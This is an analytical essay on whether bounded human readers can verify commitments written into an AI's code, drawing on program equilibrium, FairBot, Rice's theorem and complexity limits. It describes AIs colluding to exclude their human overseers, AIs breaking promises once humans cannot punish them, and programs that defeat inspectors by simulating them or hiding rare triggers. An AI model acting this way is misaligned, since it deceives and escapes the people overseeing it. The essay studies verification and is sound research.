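# Why bounded human readers cannot verify the commitments in an AI's code

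## Promises written in code and the claim that humans cannot check them

A promise supports cooperation only if the party relying on it has good reason to expect the other to keep it. Between people, that reason mostly comes from outside the promise, since courts enforce contracts and people who break their word may lose customers or friends. Since the 1980s, a small branch of game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) has examined another possible reason. If the parties are computer programs that can read each other's code before acting, the promise can be written in the code, where the other party can look for it.

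Some writers on AI safety apply this idea to advanced AI. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He holds that very capable AIs could make binding agreements by reading each other's programs, and that humans could not take part because they cannot tell from an AI's program whether it will keep its word. If he is right, humans bargaining with an AI that neither courts nor reputation can restrain lose one of the few remaining ways to make the bargain binding.

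### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

The theory starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing what the other chooses. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the game these payoffs, with Player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
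| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, each player earns 1 more by defecting and lowers the other's payoff by 2. Both therefore defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 2 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. In the one-shot version, the players meet once, so neither can punish the other later, and the payoffs already include anything else a player cares about, such as reputation or loyalty. Talking beforehand does not help, because a player who has promised to cooperate still earns 1 more by defecting, and the other player knows it.

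In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program instead of an action, and a shared computer runs both programs. He built on John von Neumann's observation that a computer can treat a program both as instructions to carry out and as a file to read and compare with other files. One player's program can therefore take the text of the other's as its input. Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

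If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player earns 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, the remaining copy defects, and the player who switched can earn at most 1. So neither player gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, meaning a set of programs, each able to read the others, from which no player gains by submitting a different program. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea, which predates the name, to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard.

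Tennenholtz also proved, much more generally, that in any game with finitely many players and actions, programs of this type can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. The programs all carry out an agreed plan as long as their texts match. If one player submits a different program, the others switch to whatever keeps that player's payoff lowest. The method therefore works for bargains with many parties and uneven shares, and in principle could work for one between humans and an AI.

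The promise is credible because each player fixes a program first, and the programs then read each other before they act. A player who means to cheat has to submit a program that cheats, and the other program reads its text before choosing an action. The argument requires that the text one side reads is the text the computer runs, and that the reader can learn what it needs to know from that text.

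Tennenholtz's program only has to compare two files, which takes no understanding of either, but this makes it very brittle. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, named it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of its exact copies. Critch observes that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect, and that a Python version will defect against a C++ version. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but somebody would have to judge in advance, outside the program, which texts belong on it. The scheme is useless for a human anyway, since a person has no source text that could match an AI's. Two parties who differ need a way to work out what an unfamiliar text does.

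### Cooperation on the strength of a proof

If two programs each run the other to find out what it does, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on without end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, later found a form of mutual simulation that works. Barasz and colleagues instead gave their program, FairBot, a proof search. FairBot takes the other program's source code and looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with FairBot. It searches in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs do. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

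FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because a proof that the program will cooperate is easy to find. It defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists (provided the axioms prove only truths). FairBot against FairBot is harder, because each copy cooperates only once it has proved that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Both searches seem bound to fail, which would make both copies defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% predicted defection.

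The two copies cooperate. The proof is short and uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic. In the proof, P stands for the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" and □P stands for "Peano Arithmetic proves P".

1. FairBot's code makes it cooperate whenever a proof of cooperation exists. Peano Arithmetic can verify this from the code, so it proves □P → P.
2. Löb's theorem states that whenever Peano Arithmetic proves □P → P, it also proves P.
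3. So a proof of P exists. The search finds it, and both copies cooperate.

Step 2 is strange because it relies on self-reference. Critch and colleagues explain that the proof of the theorem constructs a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate". The agents' ability to find proofs can be used to show that this sentence is true. Showing this also verifies the sentence, so the agents cooperate. The apparent loop doesn't block the search, because a finite proof exists.

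The two programs don't need identical source code either. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the reverse. Given both programs' code, Peano Arithmetic proves □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each, so Peano Arithmetic also proves □(A and B) → (A and B), and by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B". Two FairBots written in different programming languages therefore cooperate, whereas two CliqueBots would defect. The original FairBot searches for proofs without limit, which no physical machine can do, but Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches that stop at a fixed proof length.

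Critch and colleagues study the length-limited program as DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), also called DupocBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) confirms that DUPOC and FairBot are the same idea. Work on AI agents still draws on it. For example, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives the FairBot equilibrium in an appendix.

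Barasz and colleagues call FairBot unexploitable because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The drawback is that FairBot also defects against programs that would cooperate but whose cooperation it cannot prove. Critch and colleagues stress that DUPOC rewards only legible cooperation. If an opponent's code is too tangled for the proof search to analyse, DUPOC defects even if the opponent would have cooperated.

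Critch and colleagues also describe a counterpart to DUPOC that cooperates unless it proves that the other side will defect. When its proof search is too short to prove anything, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, and earns 0. A reader who cannot analyse the other side's code therefore either rejects honest partners or accepts dishonest ones, depending on what the reader does when no proof is found.

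Always cooperating does no better. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, cannot be exploited, and defects against a program that always cooperates. An agent like PrudentBot gains nothing by cooperating with a partner whose cooperation does not depend on what the agent will do. A human who accepts an AI's promise without being able to check it is in much the same position.

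### What a reader of code has to establish

FairBot and similar programs are toy programs a few lines long. A modern AI's program is everything that determines its behaviour, including the source code, the trained weights (the numbers, often many billions, that training sets inside a neural network) and the software that runs them. A commitment is the property that such a program does what was promised in every situation the promise covers. If an AI promises to leave a tenth of its resources to humans after some date, the promise covers every situation that might arise after that date, including those in which the AI would gain a lot by keeping the tenth.

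A commitment here is a behavioural property of a program (logicians say "semantic"), meaning that it depends only on what the program does and not on how it is written. "Cooperates with FairBot" is a behavioural property, but "is identical to CliqueBot" is not, because two programs can behave alike while their texts differ. A bounded reader is a person or machine that tries to establish such a property with limited time, memory and computation. Every real reader is bounded, including AIs, but this section is about humans, alone or in groups. Whether they can verify a commitment depends on how their resources compare with the size and difficulty of the program.

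Such a reader may want to know what the code says or what the program will do. Suppose an AI's source code contains a routine that pays out the promised tenth. Anybody who knows the programming language can find the routine and confirm that it is there. But if the rest of the code never calls the routine, or calls it only under conditions that never occur, the program will not pay. FairBot's guarantee depends on knowing how the other program will behave, whereas CliqueBot can do without that knowledge only because it accepts no code except its own.

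The last is what the AI intends, which writers on the subject do not always distinguish from what it will do. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of how future AIs might bind themselves, defines the ability to commit as the ability to give others a picture of one's future behaviour that matches one's own picture, or one's genuine intentions. It also concedes that an agent's picture of itself may not match what the agent ends up doing. That gap is wide for an AI that will keep learning or rebuild itself, because it could sincerely intend to pay and be wrong about what it will later become. Even if humans could find out what an AI now intends, that would not establish that it will keep its commitment.

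### Where the claim comes from

The claim about humans has two main sources. The earlier is *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of 43 points on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues in item 34 that humans cannot participate in coordination schemes between superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than any human, because "humans can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences". He calls it natural and obvious that, in a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences with different goals, the 20 will cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

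Item 35 applies the same reasoning to setting AIs to police one another. Yudkowsky imagines one AI designing a nanotechnological system and another inspecting the design, when both secretly want things that humans do not. The designer could commit to sharing the proceeds with any inspector that approves the design. The inspector would have to be able to verify this commitment, which he notes human-level minds could not do. The two AIs can thus make a deal that excludes the people who set them against each other.

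Item 34 is two clauses long and gives its reason in parentheses, so on its own it persuades mainly those who already agree. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that none of his points is about impossibility in principle. He thinks humans might solve all of these problems given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that they will get neither. Read this way, item 34 predicts what humans will be able to do in the time they have, which is a more modest claim than a theorem about what readers can know.

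The fuller version is *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025. It considers the case most favourable to a deal, in which a laboratory is negotiating with an AI it has built while a reckless competitor is two months from completing a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and that AI. The laboratory's AI has every reason to want an honest bargain in which humans let it grow powerful enough to stop the competitor and it treats them well afterwards.

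In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares grant for the sake of argument that this AI could bind itself. They argue that the bargain would still fail because humans cannot tell an AI that has bound itself from one that is lying, deluded or simply mistaken about what it will do as a superintelligence. They compare this to the used-car market, where dishonest dealers make it harder for honest ones to sell. They consider it even more realistic that the AI would keep deals with parties who can tell which AIs will keep their word, and break deals with everyone else. They call humans "gullible" because humans cannot look at an AI and work out how its mature form would decide. They cite FairBot as evidence that agents who can read each other can enforce promises, but conclude that humans lack the ability this requires.

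### The argument in five steps

Neither text sets the argument out in order. With the gaps filled in, it runs as follows.

1. To rely on a promise, a party must be able to tell those who will keep it from those who will break it.
2. Where the promise rests on code, telling them apart means establishing a behavioural property of the program over every circumstance the promise covers.
3. Humans cannot establish such a property of an advanced AI by reading its program.
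4. Humans have no tools that could establish it for them and that they can trust on independent grounds.
5. So humans cannot join agreements that rest on reading code, although AIs might.

Premise 1 need not require certainty about the outcome. Critch and colleagues analyse a variant of DUPOC that cooperates with probability *q* once it has proved that the other side cooperates with probability at least *q*. Two such programs with large enough search limits both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or 80% for *q* = 0.9. But the reader must still be able to establish the odds, and according to the supplement, humans cannot do even that for a future superintelligence.

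Premise 2 covers only promises that rest on code. As long as humans can switch an AI off, or reward it again next month, they have other grounds for relying on it, and the supplement itself acknowledges that weaker AIs may keep their deals. The argument applies once those grounds are gone, and the human reader then has a much harder task than FairBot. FairBot only has to prove that one program, given FairBot's code, outputs "cooperate" in one encounter. A promise about the treatment of humanity covers an open-ended range of situations, and if the AI is going to change itself, the reader must show that the promise will also hold for whatever today's program turns into.

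The conclusion depends most on Premise 3, which both sources assert more than they argue for. Yudkowsky says elsewhere in his list that nobody knows what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of a trained network, which is a reason for thinking the premise true of present systems. Other possible reasons include logical limits on any reader, the amount of work checking takes, the ordinary mistakes of human reviewers, and deliberate concealment. The choice among these reasons matters because the conclusion distinguishes humans from AIs, and so needs a reason that affects the two differently. If the check were logically impossible for any reader, AIs could not perform it either, whereas a lack of time or skill might stop a human but not a superintelligence.

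Whether a human can check a commitment also depends on what the human is reading. Critch remarks that access to each other's source code is "an extreme scenario for two humans, but trivial for computer systems". Access to a text does not guarantee understanding, though humans sometimes have both. Critch and colleagues tentatively extend their results to human institutions, such as two companies that open their bylaws, policies and staff to each other's inspectors and are each disposed to cooperate once they know the other will. If that extension is sound, being human does not rule a party out of such agreements. The problem, if premise 3 is right, is how hard this particular kind of program is for a human to understand.

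Premise 4 rules out the most natural solution, which is to have a machine read the code. The supplement discounts any tools the AI itself might supply, since humans could not tell whether those tools worked. It also rejects the suggestion of running an AI through a theorem prover, software that checks or finds mathematical proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows of a theorem that is provable for an AI acting in an unknown environment and that also amounts, in plain terms, to the AI being good for everyone. This objection applies to one very ambitious theorem. A promise to do something narrow and well defined would require a smaller theorem, and the reply does not settle whether humans could obtain one.

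The claim at the end of step 5, that AIs might succeed where humans fail, is less certain than item 34 suggests. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that the early literature pictured AIs with clean, compact designs, while current progress comes mainly from training ever larger systems whose workings their makers understand poorly. Superhuman AIs built this way could be as opaque to each other as human brains are. They might even be worse than humans at judging each other's honesty, since humans share an evolutionary history and separately trained AIs would not. Such systems could eventually redesign themselves to be readable if the gains from trade were large enough, but an inspector would still have to rule out that the other AI had secretly changed something in its surroundings before the redesign. On this account, humans could not use this form of agreement,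 and AIs could not use it either, at least for a while.

The supplement also claims that a superintelligence would have no motive to keep a promise to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training will not produce anything like human honour, and that the AI will lose nothing by breaking a promise once humans can no longer punish it for doing so. This claim is separate from whether humans can check the AI's commitments. An AI could have an excellent motive for keeping its word, and humans could still have no way to confirm that it would. FairBot, meanwhile, cooperates with its copies without having any honour.

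The two claims are connected in one respect. According to the supplement, a past promise can affect later conduct if the people who made the deal were able to identify promise-breakers and would have refused to deal with them. The claim that an AI lacks a practical motive to keep its promise therefore depends on premises 3 and 4, and anyone who rejects either premise has reason to doubt that claim too. Whether an AI also lacks a motive of honour depends on what training puts into it, which requires a different kind of evidence.

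## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves open

Premise 3 holds that humans cannot establish an AI's commitment by reading its program. Two theorems seem to come close to proving that nobody can establish such a thing about any program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Yudkowsky does not base item 34 on these theorems, but several other writers have used them to argue that nobody can verify the good behaviour of an advanced AI.

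### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes, and otherwise it runs forever. Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. Running it cannot confirm that a program runs forever, because one that has not finished after a year may still finish tomorrow. The halting problem is to find a method that reads the text of any program, including any input it needs, and always finishes with a correct answer about whether the program halts.

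Turing proved that no such method exists. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, give a compact version of the argument. Suppose somebody offers a method A, which is itself a program. Write another program, G, that does the following:

1. G gets a copy of its own text and hands it to A. (Programs can do this, for example by copying the part of the memory that holds their code.)
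2. If A answers "halts", G goes into an endless loop.
3. If A answers anything else, G stops at once.

If A answers that G halts, G runs forever, and if A answers that G does not halt, G stops, so A is wrong either way. The argument does not depend on how A works, so every candidate method fails on some program. A can avoid a mistake only by answering "don't know". G then stops, so A has said nothing false but has failed to report that G halts.

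### From halting to promises

Suppose an AI has promised never to touch a reserve, the tenth of its resources that it leaves to humans. Let C stand for any computation at all, and consider a program that does two things in order:

1. Run C to its end.
2. Take the reserve.

Call this the reserve program for C. It breaks its promise if C halts. If C runs forever, it keeps the promise, because it never reaches the second line. (A more realistic version would do useful work and run C in the background, which changes nothing.)

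Suppose an inspector had a method that could decide, for every program, whether the program keeps this promise. For any computation C, the inspector could then write the reserve program for C and apply the method to its text to learn whether C halts. Turing proved that no method can do this for every computation, so the inspector's method cannot exist. Logicians call this kind of argument a reduction.

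The choice of C can make even a two-line program very hard to judge. For example, C could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. Checking the promise would then mean settling Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

Rice's theorem covers every behavioural property of programs. A program computes a function, which gives an output for each input on which the program halts and no output for the others. A property is behavioural if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no method that works from a program's text can finish with the correct answer for every program. An AI's long-term conduct fits this form if the input is the record of everything the AI has observed so far and the output is its next action.

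Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reproduces the standard proof. It works like the reserve program, with a more general second line:

1. Take a program that runs forever on every input. Assume that it has the property, as it does if the property is never taking the reserve.
2. Pick some program B that lacks the property. The theorem assumes that one exists.
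3. For any computation C, write a program T that, on any input, runs C to its end and then does whatever B would do with that input.
4. If C runs forever, T never produces an output, so it behaves like the program in step 1 and has the property. If C halts, T behaves like B and lacks the property.
5. A method for deciding the property would therefore decide whether C halts, which no method can do.

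If the program in step 1 lacks the property, pick a B that has it, and the argument works with the two answers exchanged.

Properties of the text fall outside the theorem. A simple search can decide, for any program, whether it contains the instruction "take the reserve".

### How writers have applied the theorem to AI

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) assumes a computable "judge" that takes an AI's input and output and returns True if the output is acceptable. The paper shows that no verifier can determine whether an arbitrary AI satisfies the judge on every input. The proof uses an AI that runs the verifier on its own code. This AI produces an unacceptable output on some input if the verifier approves the code, and behaves acceptably if the verifier rejects it. The construction is the same as for the program G, with the judge's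 approval in place of halting.

Melo and colleagues stress that the theorem applies to arbitrary AIs, so it does not show that safe AI is impossible. They recommend building AIs from parts with proven properties, combined by operations that preserve those properties, instead of inspecting finished systems.

They also claim that guaranteeing that an AI halts makes its other properties decidable, and the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), repeats this. A variant of the reserve program shows that this claim is too strong. Given the day number *d*, the variant runs the first *d* steps of C, takes the reserve if C has finished by then, and otherwise leaves it alone. The variant halts every day, but it keeps its promise on all days only if C never halts, so no general method can decide whether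 such programs keep their promises.

Melo and colleagues' argument covers inputs of a fixed length. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so a checker could in principle try them all. This works because the number of cases is limited, and halting alone does not limit it. One of their proposals is a counter that permanently shuts the system down after a fixed number of steps. This does limit the cases, because a program that stops within N steps can read at most N symbols of its input. An AI with this counter could make a checkable promise for a limited period, but humans would want more from an AI that promises to leave them a tenth of everything indefinitely.

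Gumbau Mezquita draws a much stronger conclusion, that no AI can be both fully general and certifiably safe over time, however good the engineering. Part of the argument relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorems. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes Peano Arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, can neither prove nor refute some statements. He also showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any system able to describe a general AI must include Peano Arithmetic, so there will be safe AIs whose safety the system cannot prove.

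In the reserve program, let C search through all the proofs in F, a consistent system of this kind, and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. Because F is consistent, C never halts and the program keeps its promise. F cannot prove this, since the proof would amount to a proof that F is consistent. But a stronger system may prove the program safe, and so may a reader who trusts F for other reasons.

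So every such system misses some safe programs, but the AI that humans are negotiating with need not be one of them. Gödel's theorem applies to Peano Arithmetic, yet two FairBots can each prove in it that the other will cooperate.

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) also start from Gödel and Turing. They argue that sufficiently general AIs will behave in undecidable ways, and that perfect alignment with human values is therefore unattainable. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a system can be powerful enough to make some questions about it undecidable while the question a deal depends on is still easy to answer. An AI might be able to run any computation but spend resources only through one routine, which refuses every request to draw on the reserve. No general method can predict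 whether this AI's computations will finish, yet a few lines of code are enough to show that it never spends the reserve. They do not show that it will never get hold of the reserve by other means, such as persuading a human to hand it over.

A further problem arises when an AI rewrites itself, which Gumbau Mezquita represents as a rule that turns each program into its successor. The paper uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for many such rules, no method can decide for every program whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita infers that even an inspector who knows that today's program is safe has no method for telling whether its successor will be.

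That inference fails on the paper's own example. In that example, a program counts as safe if it answers on every input, and the rule produces a successor that can answer only on the input 0. An inspector who knows that today's program is safe therefore knows that its successor will not be. The undecidable question is whether today's program is safe.

Other rules do create the difficulty. If an AI leaves the reserve alone today but will turn itself into the reserve program tomorrow, predicting its conduct requires deciding whether C halts. A rule can also make prediction easy, for example by copying the spending routine unchanged into every new version and allowing no other way to spend.

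Gumbau Mezquita also claims that an AI can evade any practical, bounded check. Under the definitions used, a verifier sees only how a program behaves on a finite number of inputs. The proof describes a program that behaves acceptably on those inputs and unacceptably on all others. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it does not apply to a verifier that reads code, because a finite argument about a program's text can cover infinitely many inputs. If a program's only instruction is to leave the reserve alone, a reader knows without any tests that it will always do so. The reader would also find the instruction to misbehave in the program that the proof describes.

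### Judging one program at a time

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it does not determine how hard any particular program is to analyse. For a single program, the question is never undecidable in the technical sense, because either a method that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right. Finding out which is right may be trivial, as when C adds 2 and 2 and anyone can see that the reserve program will take the reserve almost at once, but it may take centuries if C searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in general, but accepts that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

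C-RASP is a small programming language that describes what transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, can compute, such as whether the brackets in a text balance. No method can decide for every C-RASP program even whether the set of inputs it accepts is trivial. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless presents an automatic checker for C-RASP programs, which translates them into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has powerful checking tools. For each test problem, finding a suitable program and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total. These programs are tiny compared with a language model.

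In a negotiation, however, the AI chooses the program, not the reader. If it means to cheat, it can submit one that is hard to analyse, so the human side needs a safe way to respond when analysis fails.

### Refusing what one cannot decide

Rice's theorem allows sound verifiers, which never approve a program that lacks the property but may reject or fail to decide some programs that have it. A verifier that rejects every program is sound but useless. DupocBot uses a more useful one, defecting unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A human could follow the same policy by refusing any deal with a reserve program whose C code nobody understands.

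Under this policy, a sound verifier that always finishes must reject infinitely many programs that would have kept the promise. If it rejected only finitely many, somebody could add a list of them to the verifier, and it would then decide the property for every program, which Rice's theorem rules out.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit even for verifiers that estimate probabilities and only have to be well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the programs to which they assign a 90% chance of halting do halt.

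The practical harm from rejecting honest programs depends on which ones the verifier rejects. An AI that wants the deal has a strong incentive not to submit one of them.

### Programs that are easy to check

Whoever writes a program can often choose one with a short proof. An honest AI that does not plan to take the reserve can leave out the line of code that takes it. Melo and colleagues describe a more general design, in which a filter applies the judge to each output before it takes effect and substitutes a harmless default if the judge rejects it. The whole system then meets the judge's criterion however opaque the AI inside it is, provided that this AI always halts.

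They concede that the main difficulty is writing the judge. A judge that guards a reserve might be short, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises good treatment of humanity. Another drawback, according to Gumbau Mezquita, is that an AI that must prove each action safe before taking it cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

In a comment on *AGI Ruin*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger took Rice's theorem to show that nobody can, in general, check whether a model has a given behavioural property, even with access to its internal mechanism. But he added that this does not rule out checking a mechanistic property (one about how the program works inside) that implies the behavioural one. In the example of the reserve, one such property is that the program contains no instruction that can spend the reserve and no means of adding one. If the code is suitably written,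 a reader can confirm this line by line, and it implies that the program never spends the reserve.

A program with the mechanistic property will keep its promise, but a program can also keep its promise without that property. The reserve program for the Goldbach search contains the forbidden instruction but may never reach it. A reader who insists on the mechanistic property will reject that program even if it would have kept its promise, so this method is sound but incomplete. It also requires somebody to find a suitable mechanistic property and recognise it in the program. That is easy when a programmer has put all spending into one routine, but may be much harder in a network whose structure came from training.

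### Finite machines

Turing's and Rice's theorems concern idealised computers with unlimited memory. A system is Turing-complete if it can compute whatever such a computer can. Jiang and colleagues cite proofs that verifying transformers is undecidable, and several proofs that transformers become Turing-complete when they can write out intermediate steps on a scratchpad, a technique known as chain of thought. Turing-completeness requires a scratchpad that can grow without limit.

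A network on a real machine has a fixed number of weights, stores numbers to a fixed precision and reads inputs of limited length. It therefore computes a finite function, which somebody could in principle write out as a table. Similarly, a computer with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible states, so a program that receives no further input either halts within 2^M steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever. Undecidability does not apply to such machines, but the table may be far too large to check. An input of just 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of plain text, has more than 10^300 possible values.

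The unlimited computer is also a better model of some AIs than this suggests. Melo and colleagues point out that an AI agent is a network inside a loop, which feeds outputs back in as inputs and may never end. One pass through the network is a finite function, but an agent that can store files or acquire more machines has no limit that anyone knows in advance. Gumbau Mezquita argues similarly that a guarantee would have to hold on whatever hardware the AI uses next. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement holds in every finite structure. On this argument, the guarantee is still undecidable in general, even though each machine is finite.

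That theorem, too, is about arbitrary statements. A proof about one program can hold for machines of every size, as it does for an AI whose only spending routine protects the reserve. Without such a proof, a reader checking an AI's open-ended promise may face something close to the idealised problem.

### Why undecidability proves too much

Turing's and Rice's theorems apply to any method that a computer could carry out, which includes every method available to a superintelligent AI running on a computer. If undecidability prevented humans from ever relying on an AI's code, it would also prevent the agreements that Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to make with each other.

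Gumbau Mezquita argues that any AI capable of auditing a general AI must itself be general, so nobody can certify the auditor, and adding a second auditor only repeats the problem. On this view, no reader can do what Yudkowsky expects of superintelligences. If AIs can verify each other, they must do it by analysing particular programs, refusing doubtful ones and submitting programs with manageable proofs. The theorem does not rule out humans doing the same.

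One well-known argument from Gödel's theorem favours humans over machines. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that humans can see the truth of statements that a formal system cannot prove, and so have mathematical insight that no machine can have. Critics reply that humans cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound, an objection that Panigrahy and Sharan trace to Turing.

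Panigrahy and Sharan prove something narrower. A human who trusts the verifier A to make no false claims can prove that the program G halts. A can never answer "halts", because giving that answer would make it false, and so G stops. Likewise, if G consults a human expert instead of A, an AI that trusts the expert can conclude that G halts, while the expert cannot say so without making it false. Each reader is unable to judge a program that depends on that reader's own verdict, so neither side gains a general advantage.

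The construction does favour the stronger party in one respect. G has to run the verifier to do the opposite of its verdict, so, as Melo and colleagues observe, it needs at least the verifier's computing resources. An AI that could simulate its human inspectors accurately could write a program that breaks its promise if they approve it and keeps it if they do not. The inspectors could not do the same to the AI, because they could not simulate it. They would still be safe if they approved only programs they had proved would keep the promise. Their disadvantage comes from a difference in computing power, which Turing's and Rice's theorems do not cover because they assume every reader has unlimited time and memory.

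## The cost of checking a program within a limited budget

Real readers, unlike those in Turing's and Rice's theorems, have limited time and computing power, and some have more than others. A computer could answer many questions about programs in principle, but would need longer than any human institution will last. If such limits stop humans from checking a commitment, they might not stop an AI with far more computing power. Yudkowsky's claim depends on this difference between humans and AIs.

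### A program that can afford to run its reader

Suppose an inspector has a method, R, for deciding whether a program keeps its promise, and can run R for at most T steps of computation. Somebody who knows R can write a program D that does the following:

1. D hands R a copy of D's own text and runs R for T steps.
2. If R approves the text, D takes the reserve.
3. If R rejects the text or has not answered, D leaves the reserve alone.

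R therefore either approves a cheating program or fails to approve an honest one. D is the program G from the halting problem with a time limit added. Because of the limit, D always finishes, in slightly more than T steps, so whether it keeps its promise is decidable. An inspector with a large enough budget can run D and see, but R cannot get the answer right within T steps, however it is designed.

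Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the general result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. It shows that computers can solve some problems only if they are given enough extra time. In the standard model, a time limit of T steps has to be multiplied by a factor that grows slightly faster than the logarithm of T. So however much time a reader has, there are programs it will misjudge or fail to judge that a reader with sufficiently more time can judge correctly.

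D is built to defeat R in particular, so another inspector with the same budget but a different method might judge D correctly, unless D has the resources to run both methods. D's designer also needs an accurate copy of R, which is easy to get if R is a published software tool and much harder if R is the judgement of a team of people.

### One bad input among very many

A program can take a lot of computation to check even if it doesn't contain a copy of its reader. Suppose a program reads n bits, runs for a fixed time, and then either keeps or breaks its promise. It can be rewritten as a circuit of logic gates that outputs 1 if the promise is broken and 0 otherwise. The reader wants to show that this circuit outputs 0 for every n-bit input.

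If the circuit breaks the promise on some input, that input is short evidence of the failure, and anybody can confirm it by running the circuit. The question "does this circuit ever break the promise?" is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that can be checked quickly. The reader's question, whether the circuit never breaks the promise, is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have such evidence. Each question is also complete for its class, meaning that a fast method for answering it would provide a fast method for every other problem in the class.

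In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) sketches the standard proof in terms of AI safety. For any logical formula, one can build a program that behaves safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. The program is safe on every input only if the formula is a tautology, meaning it is true whatever values its variables take. Recognising tautologies is coNP-complete, so checking such programs is at least as hard. Yao concludes that aligning AI through machine learning is logically impossible, a far stronger claim than this result supports.

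Every known method for solving coNP-complete problems takes time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, which is a form of the open question of whether P equals NP. Most specialists also expect NP and coNP to be different classes. If they are, then in any proof system some circuits that never break the promise have no short proof of it, so even a partner who wanted to prove its good faith could not always do so with a short proof for the circuit it had.

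A trigger is a rare input on which a program departs from its usual behaviour. Suppose a program behaves as promised on every 64-bit input except one. There are 2^64 such inputs, or about 18 billion billion, so a tester who tries a billion every second needs about 585 years to try them all. Testing a large AI would be slower, and at a thousand inputs a second the same search takes 585 million years. The trigger could look simple, since 64 bits is only eight characters of plain text.

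Each additional bit in the trigger doubles the work, so multiplying a reader's computing power by a million extends the search by only about 20 bits. A million of the faster testers would finish the 64-bit search in about five hours, but they would need around 10^16 years for a 128-bit trigger. AIs can therefore outdo humans by brute force only on a fairly narrow range of problems, and beyond that range a superintelligence also needs a better method.

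A reader with black-box access can query the program but cannot see inside it, so they can only try inputs one by one. A reader with white-box access sees the full code or weights. If the code plainly compares its input with a fixed 64-bit number and takes the reserve when they match, this reader finds the trigger in seconds. However, cryptography can hide the matching input even from someone who reads the comparison.

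### What a run of clean tests establishes

A tester who cannot try every input can try a random sample. Let p be the fraction of inputs on which the program violates a commitment. The chance that N random tests reveal no violation is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) for small p. This falls to 5% when pN is about 3, so after N clean tests the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below roughly 3/N.

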